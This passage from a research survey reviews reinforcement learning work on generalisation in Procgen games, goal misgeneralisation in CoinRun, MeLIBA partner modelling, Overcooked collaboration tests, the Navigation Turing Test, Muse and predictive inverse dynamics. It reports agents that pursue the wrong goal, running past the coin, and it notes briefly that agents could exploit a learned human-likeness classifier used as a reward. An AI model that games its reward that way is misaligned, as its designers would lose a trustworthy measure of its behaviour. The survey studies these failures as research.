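Raileanu and Fergus point to a cause of overfitting that SNI doesn't address. Agents usually use one network for both the policy and the value estimate. In the game Ninja, two levels can begin with equivalent screens that call for the same action, but one takes 24 steps to finish and the other 50. Because later rewards count for less, the shorter level has a higher value, and the network can predict this only by memorising level-specific details such as the background colour. The policy then uses the same features. SNI gives the critic a cleaner signal, but in IBAC the policy and the critic still share the encoding z, so an accurate critic may still push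 level-specific details into it. Their method, IDAAC, gives the critic its own network. It also trains the policy's features not to encode which of two screens came first in an episode, since that would reveal how many steps remain.

A score relative to PPO can also hide how little an agent has learned. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, after 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels and random play averaged 3.54. On new levels, the agents averaged 3.00 and random play 3.15. A method could therefore match or slightly beat PPO on new Heist levels and still be no better than random play. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, random play scored 3.28 out of 10 on new levels, and a PPO agent scored 5.72 after a short training run of 8 million steps.

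Keshari also checked the evaluation code of twelve projects, including IBAC-SNI. IBAC-SNI's test scores are running averages over episodes played during training, so they measure several successive versions of the policy rather than the final one. The training scores are computed the same way, so comparing the two is fair.

### Uncertainty in unseen levels

Igl and colleagues treated new images and hidden rules as separate problems, but later work suggests that they overlap. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lu, Lee and colleagues found that a bottleneck also helps when the physics changes, provided the penalty increases gradually during training. One of their agents could balance a pole on a cart even when the physical parameters were more than ten times larger than in training.

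Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, that an agent with limited training can't be sure how to read a new screen, even if the screen shows everything, so part of the task is hidden from the agent's point of view. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. A map at the entrance shows where they are, and the robot learns to read the maps in its training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so looking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, could be the better strategy. Ordinary training never teaches this because the map is always better in the training zoos.

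Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The agent guesses the category of a picture, losing one point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has used 20 guesses. Suppose it gives one label a probability of 0.64 and another 0.36. An agent that always repeats the likelier label loses 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points on average, while one that switches after a wrong guess loses only 0.36. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, and loses about 0.96 points on average. A standard agent in their experiment learned to repeat its first guess, because that guess was always right on the training pictures.

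Part of the benefit of noise may be that it makes the agent train as if some information were hidden, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest is why methods such as Igl's generalise well. But they also prove that a policy whose randomness ignores what the agent is uncertain about can perform arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. In a maze, for example, an agent should move decisively where it recognises the layout and try different directions where it doesn't.

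Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of the four makes likely, so it is more random where they differ. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

Keshari's results fit this argument. In the game Miner, agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy, but only 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that without randomness the agents kept repeating a sequence of moves that failed, though the experiments don't establish this.

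The best solution to Ghosh's problem is an agent that learns from its failures within a level, much as a VariBAD agent updates its belief. SNI and IBAC only change how the network trains, and neither gives the agent a way to do this.

### Agents that ignore the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that has only learned to run to the end can score as highly as one that has learned to collect coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal.

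The critic had also learned the wrong goal. It gave high values to screens near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, agents went straight through in all 114 cases where they reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

Regularisation offers no obvious solution, because nothing in the training levels distinguishes the two goals. An information bottleneck discourages the agent from encoding both the coin and the wall, but it doesn't determine which one the agent keeps. The test levels in Igl's experiments also had the coin at the end, so the scores measure how well the agents cope with new obstacles and scenery, but not whether they were looking for the coin.

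More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then found it wherever it was in new levels.

Designers may not know which variation is missing, and rare exceptions may have little effect on training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain the second problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. They instead choose training levels by regret, the difference between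 the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. Regret can be close to 1 in a level where the agent ignores the right goal, so the agent practises such levels more often.

They tested this in three maze games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary random sampling, the mouse kept running to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere, but with regret-based selection 1% was enough.

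The method depends on good estimates of regret. In a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results did worse than random sampling, probably because the agent had rarely done well in the levels that mattered. Selection by regret also can't find levels that never occur, but when the method could create the missing levels by editing existing ones, it worked even if none were present at the start.

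## From adapting to tasks to adapting to people

VariBAD agents adapt to hidden goals and rules, but the Cambridge group also wanted agents that could adapt to people. In 2020, Microsoft Research's *Three new reinforcement learning methods aim to improve AI in gaming* presented VariBAD and two other methods as steps towards agents that "genuinely collaborate with human players". VariBAD was meant to let agents adapt quickly to "new situations or human collaborators".

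One of the other methods, fitted prior networks, estimates how uncertain a model should be about its predictions. Like HyperX's novelty bonus, it measures how much a trained network's output differs from that of a fixed random network. The researchers proved that the estimate is never lower than the uncertainty from exact Bayesian inference, and that it shrinks as data accumulate.

The other method, AMRL, improves an agent's memory. Recurrent networks can lose an early observation among many irrelevant later ones, so AMRL adds a running average or maximum of everything seen so far, which doesn't depend on the order of events. In a Minecraft maze, AMRL agents could recall at the end whether the cube at the start was red or green.

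### Inferring a partner's strategy

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), which extends VariBAD to cases where the unknown is another agent's strategy. At the start of each game, the agent meets partners or opponents whose policies come from a known distribution. It must maximise its return within that game, so it learns about the others while playing.

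VariBAD could in principle treat the other player as part of the environment. But the rewards would then depend on both the rules of the game and the other player's choices, and Zintgraf and colleagues expected this mixture to make learning harder. MeLIBA therefore has a separate model of the other player:

a(uₜ | sₜ, m, mₜ)

Here uₜ is the other player's action in state sₜ. The latent variable m is that player's fixed "character", and mₜ is its "mental state", which can change at every step. The mental state is needed because the other player may react to what has happened so far, for example by cooperating only after the agent has cooperated twice.

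The encoder works as in VariBAD, except that the character comes from its earlier layers and the mental state from its deeper ones. With several other players, each has its own pair of latent variables. The training bound is

ELBOₜ = E_q[log p(future actions | m, mₜ)] − KL(q(m, mₜ | hₜ) ‖ q(m, mₜ | hₜ₋₁))

The second term again uses the previous belief as the prior. The first term differs from VariBAD's because the decoder predicts the other player's future actions instead of rewards. The decoder is also recurrent because the mental state keeps changing after step t.

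The policy receives the current state and the whole belief, which here consists of the means and variances of both latent variables. It can therefore choose an action that will reveal more about the other player when that is worthwhile. Training otherwise follows VariBAD.

MeLIBA assumes that the agent can see the full state and every action the other players take. It also assumes that those players start each game with no memory of earlier ones. A person who plays repeatedly with the same agent would break the second assumption. Zintgraf and colleagues left that case to future work.

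They tested MeLIBA on two games. The first was the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither does, each loses 1. The agent played 13 rounds against one of three hand-coded opponents, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row.

The Bayes-optimal policy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves, which reveals its type. After that, the agent swerves just enough times to make the opponent swerve next, then drives straight. This earns 8 points every second round against the first type, an average of 4 per round, and 8 points every fourth round against the third type, an average of 2. Swerving every time would earn only 1 per round once the opponent had begun to swerve.

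MeLIBA learned this policy with just one number for the character and one for the mental state. After training, the first represented the opponent's type and the second represented the number of swerves. A version without the mental state failed to solve the game. LIOM, an earlier method that gives the policy a random sample from the belief instead of the whole belief, did even worse. But RL², which has no model of the opponent, also learned the Bayes-optimal policy quickly.

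The second game, Treasure Hunt, was cooperative. Two agents on a 10×10 grid collected coloured coins and took them to banks of the same colour. They got a reward of 0.1 for picking up a coin, 1 for delivering it correctly and −1 for taking it to the wrong bank. One hand-coded partner collected only the first colour, another only the second, and a third alternated. Partners stood still when no coin of the right colour was available, so the agent did best by working out its partner's preference and collecting the other colour.

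MeLIBA averaged 10.1 over three training runs, compared with 7.7 for RL² and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt. A simple classifier could accurately identify the partner's type from MeLIBA's latent variables, but only partly from RL²'s memory. Predicting the partner's actions seems to have helped the agent learn the partner's type. The rest of MeLIBA's design made no difference here, since LIOM scored 10.2 and the version without a mental state scored 10.0. Better-built recurrent agents later matched or beat VariBAD on many single-agent tasks, and they might also narrow the gap with MeLIBA in Treasure Hunt.

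None of the partners or opponents was human. Each game had only three types of them, and the agent met the same types in training and testing. For agents that would play video games with people, Zintgraf and colleagues suggested using imitation learning on human data to build a more realistic distribution of partners.

### Bleeding Edge and Overcooked

The group's work on human partners took place mainly in Project Paidia, a collaboration with the studio Ninja Theory. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Paidia*, the researchers chose Ninja Theory's game Bleeding Edge because its characters have to work together to score points and defeat their opponents. People are hard to predict, so a developer cannot easily script a good teammate. The project released a demonstration in which trained agents coordinated with one another, but did not report how well the agents played alongside people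 or whether people liked having them as teammates.

"Learning to Collaborate with Human Players" was a parallel project with the University of California, Berkeley. Microsoft Research lists its members as Hofmann and Sam Devlin from Cambridge, and Anca Dragan and the doctoral student Micah Carroll from Berkeley. All four contributed to *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to test agents that collaborate with people.

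The study used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. They share a reward for each soup. An agent can earn a high average reward with familiar partners and still fail in unusual situations, so Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Each test places the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent responds that way in time.

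Some tests concern unusual states of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others concern the partner's behaviour, such as when a partner carrying soup won't go around the agent, so the agent has to step aside. In a third group, the agent needs memory to recognise what kind of partner it has. For example, if the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over its work.

Knott and colleagues trained agents on four kitchen layouts with two kinds of simulated human partner. One was made by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action a person would take in each state, here from recordings of 28 to 31 games per layout between pairs of people. The other was a hand-designed planner with human-like habits, such as pausing between tasks as if to think.

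No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. A version of the planner set to play as well as possible scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on partner behaviour and 75% on the memory tests. The planner has almost no memory, so a high score on the memory tests does not prove that an agent has recognised its partner.

The unit tests and average reward often led to different conclusions. Agents that started training episodes from situations in the recorded human games did better on the tests, but their average reward with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Training with a population of cloned partners instead of one improved both measures, while a population of planners generally had no effect or made both worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners varied too much for the agents to learn from.

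Knott and colleagues first tested agents in games with real people, but the players differed so much that the results were too noisy to interpret without very large samples. Their main results therefore come from simulated partners. They proposed meta-learning as a next step, so that an agent could adapt to its particular human partner during play. MeLIBA was designed for this kind of adaptation, but they did not test it.

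### Whether an agent moves like a person

The group did run studies in which people judged agents. For *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained two agents with PPO to reach a target on a large map in a Ninja Theory game. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the distance to the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image. Sixty Microsoft employees watched pairs of videos and chose the one they thought more likely to show a human player.

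Judges picked the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one, although both agents reached the target reliably. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the hybrid agent more human-like. Devlin and colleagues suggested that judgments might depend on which other videos a person has seen.

Human judgments are slow to collect, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six kinds of neural network to distinguish human from agent recordings. The best two agreed with the human majority on 85% of the comparisons between a person and an agent. But all six did poorly at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human-like, which a developer would need to know to improve an agent. The researchers also advised against using such a network as a reward, because agents could learn to exploit its mistakes.

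Two years later, an agent passed a version of this test. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) noticed that the hybrid agent swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved slowly. They penalised all three in the reward and gave the agent finer steering, with 14 possible actions instead of eight. Judges recruited online then had a median accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, compared with 83% for each of the two older agents.

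Milani and colleagues also analysed the judges' written explanations. Judges mentioned smooth movement, apparent purpose, avoiding collisions and responding sensibly to the surroundings. They looked for similar qualities in people and agents, but disagreed about which player had them.

Ninety-two people judged the new agent, but they all saw the same six pairs of videos, so the result depends heavily on which clips the researchers drew. The test also covers only a small part of what a teammate does. The judges watched a character move alone to a target and never played with it. An agent could move like a person and still ignore its teammates.

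### Learning from recorded play

The group later moved from training agents with rewards to learning from recordings of people playing. Its best-known model of this kind is Muse, also called the World and Human Action Model (WHAM), which Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues presented in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, published in Nature in 2025. In Microsoft Research's *Introducing Muse*, Ninja Theory's technical director, Gavin Costello, traces the work from an early hackathon on Bleeding Edge, through agents that behaved more like human players, to Muse.

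Muse learned from about 500,000 anonymised sessions of Bleeding Edge, equal to more than seven years of continuous play. An image encoder turns each frame of video into 540 tokens, and 16 more tokens represent the state of the player's controller. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learns to predict the next token in the alternating sequence of frames and controller actions. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and takes in ten frames, or one second of play, at a time. It can generate both the frames and the controller actions.

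The purpose was to help game designers try out ideas. Kanervisto and colleagues interviewed 27 people who work in game development and concluded from their answers that generated play should be consistent with the game's rules, offer varied continuations, and keep any changes a designer makes.

The largest model generated consistent sequences of up to two minutes, and its controller actions were nearly as varied as those of human players. To test whether changes lasted, the researchers inserted an object or character into a frame and checked whether it was still there after one second. It remained in 45% to 58% of cases when they edited one frame, depending on what they inserted, and in 85% to 98% when they edited five.

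Muse does not adapt to individual players. It learned from many anonymous players together and has no variable that represents any one of them. A player's recent actions affect its predictions only while they are in its one-second window, so it can't accumulate information about someone's habits over a match. Microsoft Research's *WHAM* describes a faster successor, WHAM-RT, which people can play in real time.

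### Predicting where the player is heading

The group has studied how agents can imitate people from only a few recordings. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour cloning with predictive inverse dynamics models (PIDMs). Other researchers had already found that PIDMs often work better, but the reason was unclear.

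Behaviour cloning maps the current state directly to an action, while a PIDM splits the problem in two. A state predictor estimates the player's state k steps later, and an inverse dynamics model then chooses the action that leads from the current state to that future one.

The advantage arises when people act differently for reasons the current state does not show. Suppose half the recorded players turn left at a fork (−1) and half turn right (+1). A behaviour cloning model that must make a single prediction with the smallest squared error will predict the average, 0, and steer straight ahead, with an average squared error of 1. If the input also shows that the player will soon be in the left-hand corridor, the model can predict −1 with no error.

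Schäfer and colleagues prove that, with perfect knowledge of the future state, the average reduction in error is

Δ = E[Var(E[a | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ] | sₜ)]

The inner average is the expected action for a given current and future state. The variance measures how much that action differs between the possible futures, and the outer average is over all current states. Δ can't be negative, and in the fork example it is 1. In practice, the state predictor's mistakes add a systematic error, or bias. Roughly, a PIDM needs no more data than behaviour cloning as long as the squared bias is no larger than Δ.

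They first tested this on four simple navigation tasks, each with 50 recordings of a human player. Behaviour cloning needed on average three times as many recordings as the PIDM to reach similar performance, and up to five times as many. The PIDM's choice of action depended strongly on the predicted future around the goals, where the player's actions varied most. Elsewhere, the PIDM behaved much like behaviour cloning.

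They then trained agents to follow a 36-second route through a practice level of Bleeding Edge, using only the video image. With 15 recordings, the PIDM reached 87% of the route's 11 milestones on average. Behaviour cloning needed 25 recordings to reach 81%. The exact saving in data is uncertain because the researchers tested only five dataset sizes, with five training runs for each.

The state predictor in Bleeding Edge was very simple. It looked up what the player had seen slightly later in a single recorded run. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* compares the PIDM agent with simple replay of the recorded button presses. The replay soon failed because network delays put it out of step with the game, while the agent corrected its course as it went.

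This agent adapts to delays and to small departures from the route, but not to a person. It follows a route it has already seen and has no human teammate whose plans it must infer. Training on one person's recordings might reproduce that person's style of play, but Schäfer and colleagues did not measure this, and copying another person would require new recordings.

A further paper on imitation, from 2026, studies training images with artificial blur, pixelation and other faults common in streamed games, according to Microsoft Research's *News & features*. The aim is to make imitation more robust and efficient when the picture is poor, much as data augmentation helped agents cope with new scenery in CoinRun.
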